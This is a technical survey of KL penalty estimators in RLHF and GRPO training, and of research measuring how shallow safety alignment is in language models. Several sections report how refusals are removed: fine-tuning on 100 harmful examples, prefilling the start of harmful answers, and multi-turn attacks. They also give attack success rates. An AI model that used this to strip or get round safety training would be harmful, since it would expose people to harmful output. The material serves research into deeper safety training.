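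Both combinations beat k3 in the loss alone, as did k1 in the reward alone. k3 in both places had the best out-of-domain results of any configuration, and k1 in the reward had the best in-domain results. The most informative result in the paper is that training with k3 collapsed when it was in the reward, was steady when it was in the loss, and did better still when it was in both. The gradient can explain these differences, but k3's value and its variance as an estimate cannot, because the estimator was the same in all three cases.

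Using k3 in the loss was one of the two configurations that trained steadily, even though its update isn't the gradient of any function of the whole policy. This weakens the more general argument in the paper's conclusion, that following a vector field that isn't the gradient of any function is likely to cause instability.

### What separates the two stable configurations

Moving from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward changes three things at once. The target at each prefix switches from the forward to the reverse KL, the penalty also affects earlier tokens, and the same β gives a different penalty strength.

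A difference in penalty strength alone could produce much of the gap. In the MATH runs, accuracy fell as β rose under both configurations, so the one that restrains the policy less at a given β should score higher. In another on-policy experiment, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on CodeIO, a task in which the model reads a program and, without running it, predicts the output from the input or the input from the output. With 15,000 problems and β = 0.1 for the penalized runs, training without a penalty did best. On a task like this, one penalized run may outscore another only because its penalty is weaker.

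Shah and colleagues also measured how far the two policies had moved. During Qwen's training, the forward KL from the reference model stayed lower with k3 in the loss, and the entropy was lower with k1 in the reward, as expected from the two targets. They say that neither measurement directly explains the difference in performance. Both measurements are totals or averages over responses to mathematics and biology questions, so they don't show at which positions the policies kept the reference model's choices. None of the tasks involves refusing a request.

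Penalty strength may also partly explain why Tang and Munos found so little difference between k2 and k3 on the same problems, since they compared rewards at equal KL. Their own explanation, that the policy stayed close to the reference model, fits poorly with the later results. Shah and colleagues used a β at least 50 times larger, which should keep the policy closer and make the direction of the KL matter even less, yet they found a clear gap.

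A difference in what the penalty covers may reconcile the two. Tang and Munos put both estimators in the loss for this comparison, so neither penalty included a token's effect on later divergence. Putting k1 in the reward includes that effect, which can be large even when the models are close at each token. If a typical log-ratio is 0.1, the coefficients that k2 and k3 place on the score differ by only about 0.005, but the KL over 500 such tokens adds up to about 2.5 nats. An early token that changes this total is therefore penalized differently when later divergence counts. This explanation is an inference from the formulas. A run with k2 in the loss would have tested it, because k2 has the right target at each prefix but leaves out the effect on later tokens.

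### When the samples are old

Large systems often generate responses and train on them in parallel, so the policy that generated a response is several updates behind the one being trained. Shah and colleagues tested this asynchronous set-up at async levels of 5, 10 and 20, which is roughly the lag in updates. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each prompt had 16 responses of up to 4,096 tokens, the batch size was 512, and β was 0.005. Training ran for up to 350 steps with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

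k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were stable at all three levels. Training with no penalty was unstable, as it was with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10 gave the same division, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every test.

The penalty helped here, unlike in the on-policy CodeIO run, though Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the gap between training with and without a penalty. Unbiasedness can't explain the ranking, because all four configurations have a biased gradient once the samples are old. It may be enough that the two stable configurations still pull the policy towards the reference model on average, while the other two don't.

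A milder form of the same problem arises when training reuses one batch for several updates. When a batch of 1,024 was split into mini-batches of 256, k1 in the reward remained stable, but k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward were more unstable than in on-policy training.

### Later evidence

*EMA Policy Gradient* confirms the mathematics, deriving the same average gradients for k1 and k3 in the loss. The training results have less support because none of the 2026 studies discussed here repeats the full grid.

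The closest thing to a replication is the FRPO experiment in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, where the lead over a penalty in the loss was less consistent and disappeared on the 4B model. Training also collapsed when the log-ratios were included in the reward before GRPO's normalization. Shah and colleagues subtract a baseline to compute the advantage but don't divide by the standard deviation, which may be why k1 in the reward was stable for them. Advice to put k1 in the reward should probably specify that the advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation.

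*ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilizing long training runs, reports a partly contrary result. It first trained with k3, then repeated the analysis with k2 to test whether the estimator mattered, and the two behaved alike. With β at 0.1 or below, training eventually collapsed, and with β = 1 it was stable but stopped improving. The paper concludes that this trade-off comes from the KL objective itself, not from how the code estimates it. For the choice between k2 and k3, this agrees with Tang and Munos's MATH result. The comparison provides little evidence about k1 in the reward, because the paper chose k2 for its gradient as a loss term, and a penalty in the loss does not reach earlier tokens.

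*What Broke & Why* recommends putting the penalty in the reward, citing earlier studies in which k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by a large relative margin on out-of-domain tests. The paper's own runs used whatever KL code its library provided at the time. Calling the margin large fits the 19% gain for Qwen much better than the 4% gain for Llama.

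## Measuring how deep safety training goes in released models

Safety researchers have compared finished models to measure how much a model changed at each position of a response. None of the training experiments described so far shows this.

### The 2024 measurement

The claim that safety alignment is shallow, reaching only a few tokens into a response, comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They tested two models that are now old, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each has a base version, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

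Aligned models rarely write harmful answers, so Qi and colleagues supplied them. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and generated answers with a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then ran both versions of each model over the same text and computed, at each position k,

KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_1…y_{k−1}) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_1…y_{k−1}) )

At position 20, for example, the KL compares what the aligned and base versions would write next after 19 tokens of a harmful answer. For both Llama and Gemma, the KL was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. The aligned versions would have started the answer differently, but after being given the start of a harmful answer, they predicted much the same continuation as the base versions.

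The curve includes the effect of all training after pretraining, so some of the early divergence may come from ordinary training in how to answer a user. A curve for harmful requests alone can't separate this effect from that of safety training.

### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

Qi and colleagues interpret the curve as showing that safety alignment uses most of its KL "budget" on the first few tokens. However, the RLHF penalty averages over the policy's own responses, whereas they scored harmful answers that an aligned model almost never writes. The two calculations use the same prefix only at the first token, where the prefix is just the prompt.

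In the comply/refuse example, the base model complies 95% of the time and the aligned model 1%. Suppose that after a refusal opening the two diverge by 0.01 nats at the second token. After a compliant opening, a model with shallow safety training also diverges from the base model by 0.01 nats, but one with deeper training diverges by 0.5 because it shifts probability back towards a refusal. The table gives the average KL at the second token, in nats.

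| Text scored | Shallow model | Deeper model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied compliant answers | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| The base model's own answers | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| The aligned model's own answers | 0.01 | 0.015 |

On supplied answers, the deeper model's curve is 50 times as high at this position, but its reverse KL, as computed for the penalty, rises by only 0.005 nats. A penalty on the reverse KL would therefore do little to prevent deeper safety training and nothing to encourage it.

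Response length also affects how the total KL divides between the first token and the rest. One Llama refusal quoted by Qi and colleagues is 325 tokens long. At 0.01 nats each, the tokens after the first would add 3.2 nats, more than the first token's 2.9. Finding the actual split would require a per-token KL curve measured on the model's own refusals.

### What a refusal opening does

On HEx-PHI, 96.1% of the aligned Llama's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of those from an updated aligned Gemma began with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues tested how much these refusal openings matter by placing them at the start of the base models' answers and letting the models continue. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

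| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The last of these worked best of the five openings tried. With the least effective opening for each model, 16.4% of Llama's answers and 14.1% of Gemma's were still harmful. The aligned versions, given no opening, produced harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time, so the best opening made a base model about as safe as an aligned one. Qi and colleagues explain that text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to fulfil the request, a pattern the base models had already learned from pretraining.

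This experiment shows that training could make a model look safe in ordinary use by changing only the opening words of its responses. The KL curve is the evidence that training had done so. The aligned models' behaviour supports this, since they became much more likely to give harmful answers when a response began without a refusal. The curve also reflects deeper training, as it rose at later positions after Qi and colleagues trained Llama on answers that start harmfully and then return to a refusal.

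### How harmful fine-tuning undoes it

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the aligned Llama on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on the benchmark rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They broke this training down by position in three ways:

- The loss, −log π_θ(y_t | prefix), started much higher on the first few tokens, because the aligned model gave compliant openings a low probability.
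- The gradient of the loss was also much larger there. For a token with a probability of 1%, the gradient with respect to its logit has a size of 0.99, compared with 0.1 for a token at 90%. Once the training text has begun to comply, the model already predicts much of what follows and has less to learn.
- The KL between the fine-tuned model and the original aligned model grew fastest over the early tokens.

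The KL in this experiment differs from the one in the main measurement. Qi and colleagues let the fine-tuned model write its own answers and computed KL(π_θ ‖ π_aligned) along them. With the aligned model as the reference, this is the same quantity as the reverse KL in an RLHF penalty, measured on the same kind of text. Yet the training used an ordinary supervised loss with no KL penalty. Divergence can therefore gather at the start of a response when there is no penalty to put it there. The result applies most directly to removing safety training, since the model's refusals already depended on its opening tokens when fine-tuning began. (Qi and colleagues went on to show that a stronger constraint on the first five tokens kept most of the refusals in place.)

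### The same shape without any training

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found an early peak in the divergence between two distributions that come from identical weights. They studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model that often complied with harmful requests. They compared the released model with a copy that received an instruction to refuse before each request. This copy served as a teacher in their training method.

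Fu and colleagues scored 500 answers that the released model had written to harmful prompts, half of them phrased adversarially. At each position, they computed a symmetric KL, the average of the two directions, over the full vocabulary. It peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after about position 30.

Since only the prompt differed, neither reinforcement learning nor a KL penalty can have caused the gap between the two distributions. A more likely cause is that answers usually reveal early whether they will comply. Once an answer has started to comply, even a model instructed to refuse increasingly predicts that the answer will keep complying. This evidence comes from one small model, but it weakens the case for treating an early peak as a sign of a training penalty.

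Fu and colleagues also averaged the KL for each token that appeared at least 15 times, using the positions where the model had chosen it, then subtracted the amount typical of those positions. The averages were highest for compliant openers such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and for formatting such as "Title" and bold markers. Most of their KL remained after the subtraction. Position is therefore partly a proxy for the point where the model commits to an answer. This remainder is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the analysis shows the ten tokens with the highest averages, and tokens selected this way tend to exceed what is typical of their positions.

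The symmetric KL makes the height of this peak hard to compare with the height of the peak in Qi and colleagues' curve. The next table shows the KL in nats at the first token of the comply/refuse example as the aligned model complies less often.

| The aligned model complies | KL(aligned ‖ base) | KL(base ‖ aligned) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.38 | 1.99 | 2.19 |
| 1% | 2.91 | 4.18 | 3.54 |
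| 0.01% | 2.99 | 8.55 | 5.77 |

KL(aligned ‖ base), the direction that Qi and colleagues used, levels off at about 3 nats because the base model already refuses 5% of the time. KL(base ‖ aligned) keeps growing as the aligned model complies less often. A symmetric KL curve can therefore have a much higher early peak for the same pair of models.

Fu and colleagues then trained the model to match the teacher by having it write its own answers and minimizing the KL to the teacher at every token. They compared this method with ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes the model on safe answers it wrote earlier under a refusal instruction. On the 500 answers, the ThinkSafe model stayed far from the teacher across the sequence, including the opening, and the model trained with the new method came closer. These curves show the difference that remains after training, so a low value means the model has learned what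 the teacher would do. The comparison favours the new method because it trains on almost exactly the quantity that the curves measure.

The same paper tests KL direction in safety training, which is rare. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with each direction and with the average of the two, using the teacher as the reference.

| KL minimized | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
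| Forward | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Reverse | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Average of the two | 15.4% | 6.4% |

The forward KL made the model slightly safer but also slightly more prone to refuse harmless requests. The average of the two directions doesn't fall between them on either measure, which suggests that chance variation between runs may explain part of the differences. These KLs pull the model towards a safer teacher, whereas an RLHF penalty keeps it close to an earlier model. Fu and colleagues did not draw separate position curves for the three versions, so the test provides little evidence about depth.

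### Moving the decision later

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed where in a response the model decides whether to comply. They prompted the model to write a line assessing the user's intent, then a line with its decision, COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns. In one version, the reward checks whether the decision matches the known nature of the conversation.

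Across five sets of such attacks, Llama answered safely an average of 59.9% of the time as released, 66.3% with the prompt alone and 90.4% after training. Qwen's rates were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%.

Ma and colleagues measured the KL from the trained model to the untrained model under the same prompt. The KL was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then fell. When they compared either prompted model with the released model without the prompt, the KL was high from the first token and stayed high. This is unsurprising because the prompt asks for a different kind of opening.

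The evidence tying the peak to the decision is weaker than this description suggests. All the models were scored on the same plain answer, which the released model wrote without the prompt and which has no assessment or decision line. The marked decision position comes from the models' own outputs. If a model typically writes its decision at token 40, the curve at position 40 shows what it would predict after 39 tokens of an ordinary reply. Scoring the structured responses themselves would better test whether divergence concentrates at the decision.

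Other experiments in the paper give more direct evidence that the decision matters. Training without the decision line lost most of the safety gain, while training without the assessment lost much less. When Ma and colleagues wrote REFUSE into the response, even the untrained models always replied safely. When they wrote in COMPLY, the untrained models often gave harmful replies, but the trained models mostly gave safe ones. Training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision, even though the KL curve declines after the decision. That curve comes from different text, so it could easily miss a change that appears only after the model has written COMPLY.

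### A sustained curve in reasoning models

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much deeper change. They trained reasoning models ranging from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. These models write out a long chain of thought before answering. A short round of supervised training taught them to assess a request, identify and justify any concern, refuse, and suggest a safe alternative. The researchers then used GRPO to reward safe reasoning, safe answers, agreement between the two, and useful advice.

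The KL from the trained model to the original reasoning model stayed high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data. The low KL on general data indicates that training didn't simply change the model's writing everywhere, which a measurement on harmful requests alone couldn't show. The training recipe was designed to produce this contrast by mixing in mathematics and programming problems and removing the part of each safety update that conflicted with them.

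Sun and colleagues present the sustained KL as evidence of deep alignment, but they don't specify whose responses they scored, and the interpretation depends on that. If they scored harmful answers, a high KL late in the text would suggest that the trained model was still less likely to continue them. If they scored the trained model's own reasoning, the high KL could instead reflect a new style of analysis throughout the chain of thought. The model might then write quite differently at token 500 without being any more likely to recover from a harmful start.

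Averaging can also change the curve's shape. At each position k, Sun and colleagues average only over responses at least k tokens long. Suppose half the responses are 100 tokens long with a KL of 0.05 at each token, and the other half are 1,000 tokens long with a KL of 0.2. The curve is at 0.125 for the first 100 tokens and then jumps to 0.2, although the KL is constant within every response. Refusals and full answers often differ in length, so such a curve is easier to interpret alongside the number of responses left at each position.

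### Comparing the curves

The measurements differ in so many respects that their shapes can't be ranked from shallow to deep.

| Measurement | Models compared | KL | Text scored | Where the KL is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, released models | Aligned and pretrained | Aligned ‖ base | Supplied harmful answers | First few tokens |
| Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning | Fine-tuned and aligned | Fine-tuned ‖ aligned | The fine-tuned model's answers | First few tokens |
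| Fu and colleagues | One model, with and without an instruction to refuse | Symmetric | Answers written without the instruction | First 10 tokens |
| Ma and colleagues | Trained and untrained, same prompt | Trained ‖ untrained | The released model's plain answers | Before and near the usual place of the decision |
| Sun and colleagues | Safety-trained and original reasoning model | Trained ‖ original | Safety data, source of responses not stated | Throughout |

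The meaning of "base" also differs between papers. Qi and colleagues use it for a pretrained model with no safety training. The starting models in the 2026 papers had already been through instruction or reasoning training, and sometimes safety training. A curve measured from such a model shows what the latest round of training or the prompt added, but leaves out any earlier change to the opening tokens.

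All of these measurements compare finished models, or one model under two prompts, so they don't directly measure the effect of a training penalty. A high KL at some position shows that the models' predictions differ substantially there. The penalty may have limited that change strongly or hardly at all, since the outcome also depends on the reward, the training data and the starting model. To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers would need to compare safety-training runs that differ only in the penalty, scored on the same text.

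Ma and colleagues come closest to comparing a policy with its reference, because their penalty apparently pulls towards the untrained model under the same prompt. They used a coefficient of 0.001, a fortieth of the β in *DeepSeekMath*, with what they call the low-variance estimator, the name their training software, verl, uses for k3. At that coefficient, with k3 in the loss, the pull on a suppressed token would match a typical advantage only once the policy had made the token about 1,000 times rarer than it is under the reference. Sun and colleagues also used 0.001 for all but their largest model. With penalties this weak, the reward and the response format are more likely than the penalty to explain where the divergence appears.

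## Gradient analyses of why safety training changes mostly early tokens

Safety training could change mostly the first few tokens for two reasons. The KL penalty could hold later tokens close to the reference model, or the training signal, meaning the reward and the data, could produce little gradient on those tokens. Three recent papers analyze the gradients of safety training and attribute the pattern to the training signal, but none compares training with and without a penalty. The algebra shows that the penalty also contributes, though its effect is smaller and depends on more conditions.

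### How the opening settles the outcome

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses a policy that minimizes the expected harm of its responses plus a KL penalty towards a base model, which serves as the reference. A function gives each finished response a harm score between 0 and 1. Partway through a response the score is still open, but it has an average over the ways in which the policy might continue:

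h_t = E[Harm(y) | y_1, …, y_t]

Each new token moves this forecast up or down, and the movements average to zero over the possible next tokens, so the forecasts form a martingale. The final score is the initial forecast plus all the movements. Because movements at different positions are uncorrelated, the variance of harm is the sum of one term per position, E[(h_t − h_{t−1})²], which Young calls the harm information at t.

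The same split gives the gradient:

∇E[Harm] = Σ_t E[ Cov( h_t , ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix) ) ]

Like the derivation of the KL gradient under PPO, this one pairs up positions. Movements before t drop out for the same reason that earlier penalties did there, and movements after t average to zero whichever token the policy draws, so only the movement at t remains.

A position thus receives a gradient only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm. If the first k tokens determine the harm score, h_t is constant after them and every later position contributes exactly zero gradient. Young calls k the harm horizon. When the score is determined more gradually, the gradient at a position is bounded and shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the position's harm information.

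Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a similar result for the probability that a response ends up aligned. A small change to the logits at a prefix affects that probability in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of an aligned ending from that prefix. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. Their formula also weights each prefix by how often the policy produces it, which they link to shallow alignment because longer prefixes are individually less probable. That weight alone can't favour early positions, because the probabilities of all the prefixes at a position add up to one as long as responses continue. However, a prefix that the policy rarely produces has little influence.

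### Shallow training without a penalty

The comply/refuse example illustrates the covariance formula. The reference model starts by complying 95% of the time. Suppose refusals are harmless and 99% of the responses that start by complying are harmful, while in the other 1% the model switches to refusing at a later token. The table gives the gradient of expected harm with respect to the log-odds of complying at the opening and the log-odds of continuing to comply at the later token.

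| The policy complies | Gradient at the opening | Gradient at the later token | Opening's share of harm information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.047 | 0.0094 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.0050 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.0098 | 0.0001 | 99% |

The gradient at the later token shrinks as compliance falls because fewer responses reach that token. Suppose each decision has its own parameter and training follows the average gradient with no KL penalty. The reward alone then produces a shallow model, in which compliance has dropped from 95% to 1% but the share of compliant answers that are harmful has dropped only from 99% to 98.6%.

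The result depends on how firmly the opening settles the outcome. If the reference model switched to refusing after 10% of its compliant openings, the gradient at the later token would start twice as large as the gradient at the opening. Training would then mostly change the later token. Once training had reduced harmful responses to 1% overall, the policy would still open with compliance 83% of the time, but only 1.2% of those responses would be harmful. These figures are calculated for a two-parameter model. No measurement of how often base models switch to refusing after a compliant opening shows which case is closer to real training.

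### What the zero-gradient result assumes

Young reports no experiments and never measures harm information. The refusal-opening test by Qi, Panda and colleagues allows a rough estimate for refusals, but it has no counterpart for compliant openings. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the rates of harmful answers from their Llama base model imply a remaining variance of at most 0.215 with no opening supplied, 0.123 after "I apologize" and 0.021 after "I apologize, but I cannot". These are upper limits because they include differences between requests. More than half of the variance could therefore remain after the first two words, but at most about a tenth remains after the longer opening. For refusals, a horizon of a few tokens looks about right.

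An exact horizon is an idealization. A language model gives every token some probability, so it can always turn back, and the later gradient is exactly zero only if turning back would not change the harm score. Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimized, holds for that ideal case. In the example above, the later gradient is small but not zero, and with a 10% chance of turning back it is larger than the earlier one.

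The theorem also describes only the average update. When a harmful response gets a low reward, the update lowers the probability of every token in it, including those that came after the outcome was settled. Over many samples the changes to these later tokens cancel, but in a short run with few harmful samples some remain as noise.

Young's main text also assumes that each position has its own parameters, whereas a transformer uses the same weights at every position. The appendix drops this assumption and finds that changing the opening also shifts the distributions beyond the horizon, but that these shifts are uncorrelated with harm. This leads to the testable prediction that, late in a harmful answer, an aligned model should show some KL from its base model but be no more likely than the base model to return to a refusal. High KL at late tokens would then be poor evidence of deep safety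 training unless someone also measured the chance of recovery.

The paper's result on where KL ends up applies more narrowly than its title suggests. It bounds the KL at each position to at most order λ² times the harm information, where λ is the weight on harm relative to the penalty, or 1/β. The proof requires λ to be small. At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, λ is 25, and the leading term of the expansion would put 14.5 nats at the opening in the example, though always refusing would produce a KL of only 3.0 nats.

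### A penalty for failing to recover

Young's remedy adds a penalty to the objective for prefixes drawn from a chosen set of harmful openings. The penalty is μγ^(t−1) times the probability that the policy's next token is not a recovery token, such as "Sorry". It has a gradient at every position, even after the harm score has settled.

Beyond the horizon, the optimal policy raises the log-odds of recovery by μγ^(t−1). If the base model recovers 1% of the time and μ is 5, the recovery rate rises to 60% without discounting, but with γ = 0.99 it is only 6% at the hundredth token. If the base model's chance of recovery is one in a million, reaching even odds takes a log-odds shift of 13.8. Young offers the derivation as theoretical support for training on answers that start harmfully and then return to a refusal, which Qi, Panda and colleagues had already tried successfully. The new objective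 is untested.

### When the base model can already finish the refusal

Young's argument applies to rewards on the policy's own responses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies training on fixed text. Its proof covers supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written refusals, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one without sampling from the policy. The proof doesn't cover PPO or GRPO.

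The argument starts from a property they call autoregressive consistency, which means that after some position t_c, the base model gives the next token of the training text a probability above 1 − ε, whether the text is a refusal or a harmful answer. The argument then has four steps.

1. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits hardly move the distribution. The squared derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits add up to less than 2ε.
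2. If the logits change at a rate of at most C as the parameters change, the distribution changes at a rate below C√(2ε).
3. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient from one late token is therefore below C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). DPO adds up the same kind of term over both responses and multiplies the result by a bounded weight.
4. One small update leaves the late predictions almost as confident as before, so the argument repeats with a slightly larger ε.

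Training then changes only the tokens that start a refusal, because the base model can already continue one. Supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty, so this account also explains the concentration in early tokens without one.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the assumption. Lyu and colleagues used 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response, to measure the probability that two Llama base models gave to each next token, but they did not measure gradients. The probability rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They describe this as a soft analogue of their assumption and argue, reasonably, that 0.5 is high for one exact token when many wordings would do.

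When the model gives the next token a probability of 50%, the bound in the proof's first step is 1. The sum of squares it limits can't exceed 0.25 for any distribution, so the bound is informative only when that probability is above 87.5%. A direct calculation gives a more useful result. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the supervised loss with respect to the logits has a size between 1 − p and about 1.4 times that.

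| Probability of the training token | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|
| 5% (an unlikely refusal opening) | 0.95 to 1.34 |
| 50% (the measured later average) | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 99% (near the idealized assumption) | 0.010 to 0.014 |

At the measured confidence, a typical late gradient is roughly half the size of one at an unlikely opening, and a refusal has far more late tokens than early ones. The average of 0.5 probably mixes many near-certain tokens with a few uncertain ones, and gradients from different tokens may point in different directions. Measuring the gradients would show how much these effects matter.

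The multi-step theorem also assumes that training stays short. Its limit on the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so the total distance the parameters can move is the same however many steps there are. With ε = 1% and the late distributions allowed to move by 0.05, the same limit would prevent the opening in our example from going from 95% compliance to 1%, unless its logits were at least 26 times as sensitive to the parameters as the bound C allows for later ones. The opening's logits may be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't show that they are.

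The mechanism is still plausible, but it explains less than it first appears to. Confidence can explain why the later tokens of a refusal change little. It isn't needed to explain why harmful continuations stay the same under supervised training, because refusal data usually contain none. DPO is more informative because its rejected responses do contain harmful continuations.

### Does the gradient decay along the response?

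In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue more broadly that gradients weaken along a response in all autoregressive training. They give two reasons. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the signal, and early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from more terms of the loss.

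They define a measure of gradient size at each position but report no values for it. The dilution argument is doubtful for transformers, because attention links any two positions directly and every token passes through the same number of layers. The other argument is partly right, since later losses do send gradients back through the internal states of earlier tokens. But the model uses the same weights at every position, so it doesn't necessarily learn less about late predictions. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured larger gradients at early tokens during harmful fine-tuning, but the low probability of a compliant opening explains these without any decay over distance.

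The measurements Bach and colleagues report are of finished models. The KL between aligned and base Llama models fell from about 1.8 nats at the start of the response to about 0.5 later. They also counted base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts there were about 45 at the first positions and 35 after position 15, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones.

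These counts are hard to interpret. Whenever two distributions differ, some tokens must be more likely under the base model, because both distributions sum to one. The paper attributes the high early count to a conflict between old and new preferences and the later count to insufficient training, so it uses the same measure as evidence of opposite conditions. The most common examples were punctuation and formatting. The paper also compared Llama 3 Instruct with the Llama 3.1 base model, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

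Their remedy is more informative than their diagnosis. They trained on 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, lowering the probability of the tokens that the base model favoured most. When an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer, success rates across four models fell from 23–96% to 0.5–44%. Training directly on harmful text can evidently change late positions a good deal. This is at least as consistent with the view that ordinary training rarely reaches such text as with the view that the decay is inherent in autoregressive models.

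### Preference data with an early signal

Young takes the harm score as given. In RLHF, a reward model learns this score from human preferences. If the opening usually reveals which response people preferred, the reward model could learn to judge by the opening, and the score itself would then have an early horizon. Young acknowledges this possibility.

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on only the first part of each response in preference datasets. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two complete responses.

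| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Dropping half of each response barely reduced accuracy. The gain on RLHFlow came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, so the cut may have removed something misleading from that dataset. On the safety questions, the Skywork model lost only two points when trained on the first quarter of each response, while the UltraFeedback model lost almost seven. In a separate test on UltraFeedback's own tasks, the first tenth of each response gave an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 88% for full responses. Guessing would give 50%, so the first tenth provided more than half of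 the improvement over guessing that full responses did.

DPO also worked about as well when the training responses were cut in half. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 24.9% after training on full responses and 25.2% after training on the first halves. With only the first quarter, the rate was 21.1%, slightly below the 21.5% it had before DPO. Qi, Qiu and colleagues also compared a DPO model with its starting point on ordinary instructions and found that the KL was highest over the early tokens, so an early peak is not limited to refusals.

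However, "early" here covers far more than the handful of tokens at issue in shallow safety alignment, since forty per cent of a 300-token answer is 120 tokens. Most of the data also have nothing to do with safety. The study makes an early horizon in the reward model more plausible but does not show where it falls.

### What the penalty adds

The case for the penalty starts from the optimum of the regularized objective. As noted at the start, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(R/β) and rescales. This has an exact form for single tokens. Define the soft value of a prefix as

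V(prefix) = β · log E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp(R(x, y)/β) | prefix ]

which averages the reward over the reference model's continuations, with extra weight on the best ones. Adding up the optimal probabilities of all responses that share a prefix gives the reference probability of that prefix times exp(V/β), apart from a constant. Dividing the result for one prefix by the result for the prefix one token shorter gives

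log π*(y_t | prefix) − log π_ref(y_t | prefix) = [V(prefix, y_t) − V(prefix)] / β

At the optimum, each token's log-probability differs from the reference model's by the change in soft value that the token brings, divided by β. Where the soft value doesn't change, the optimal policy equals the reference model exactly, so divergence is concentrated at the tokens that determine the reward. This holds for any estimator with an unbiased gradient, because the derivation uses only the objective. k1 in the reward and its full-vocabulary version both meet this condition, but k3 in the loss has a different target.

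Young gives a similar per-token formula that uses expected harm instead of soft value. The two agree when β is large but can differ widely at β = 0.04. In the example where a compliant opening leaves a 1% chance of turning back, the expected harm after that opening is 0.99, but the soft value is only −0.18, because the optimal policy could still take the 1% of continuations that end harmlessly.

That difference changes what the penalty favours. The exact optimum in this example complies 16% of the time and then almost always turns back. Its divergence is 2.1 nats at the opening and 0.7 at the later token. If the initial chance of turning back were 10%, these would be 0.4 and 1.5 nats. The penalty therefore concentrates divergence at the start only to the extent that the opening determines the outcome, and the optimum changes the harmful continuations in both cases. However, with the 1% initial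 chance, refusing every time lowers the objective by only 0.007 relative to the optimum, so the objective puts little pressure on a policy that already refuses to move towards the deeper solution.

The penalty probably does directly affect the late tokens of the policy's own refusals. The reward is flat there, but updates to the shared weights keep disturbing the distributions. A penalty counteracts this drift, so KL measured on the policy's own responses should be lower at late positions with a penalty than without one. This is an inference from the formulas, and the changes involved make little difference to safety.

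### Continuations the policy no longer visits

The curve that made shallow alignment well known was measured on supplied harmful answers, whereas training averages both the reward and the KL penalty over the policy's own responses. If the policy complies once in 1,000 responses, the tokens after a compliant opening have a weight of one thousandth in both terms. Because both terms shrink equally, the optimum at those prefixes is unchanged, but training approaches it a thousand times more slowly than if every response began with compliance. In practice, the model keeps whatever distribution it had at those prefixes when it stopped complying.

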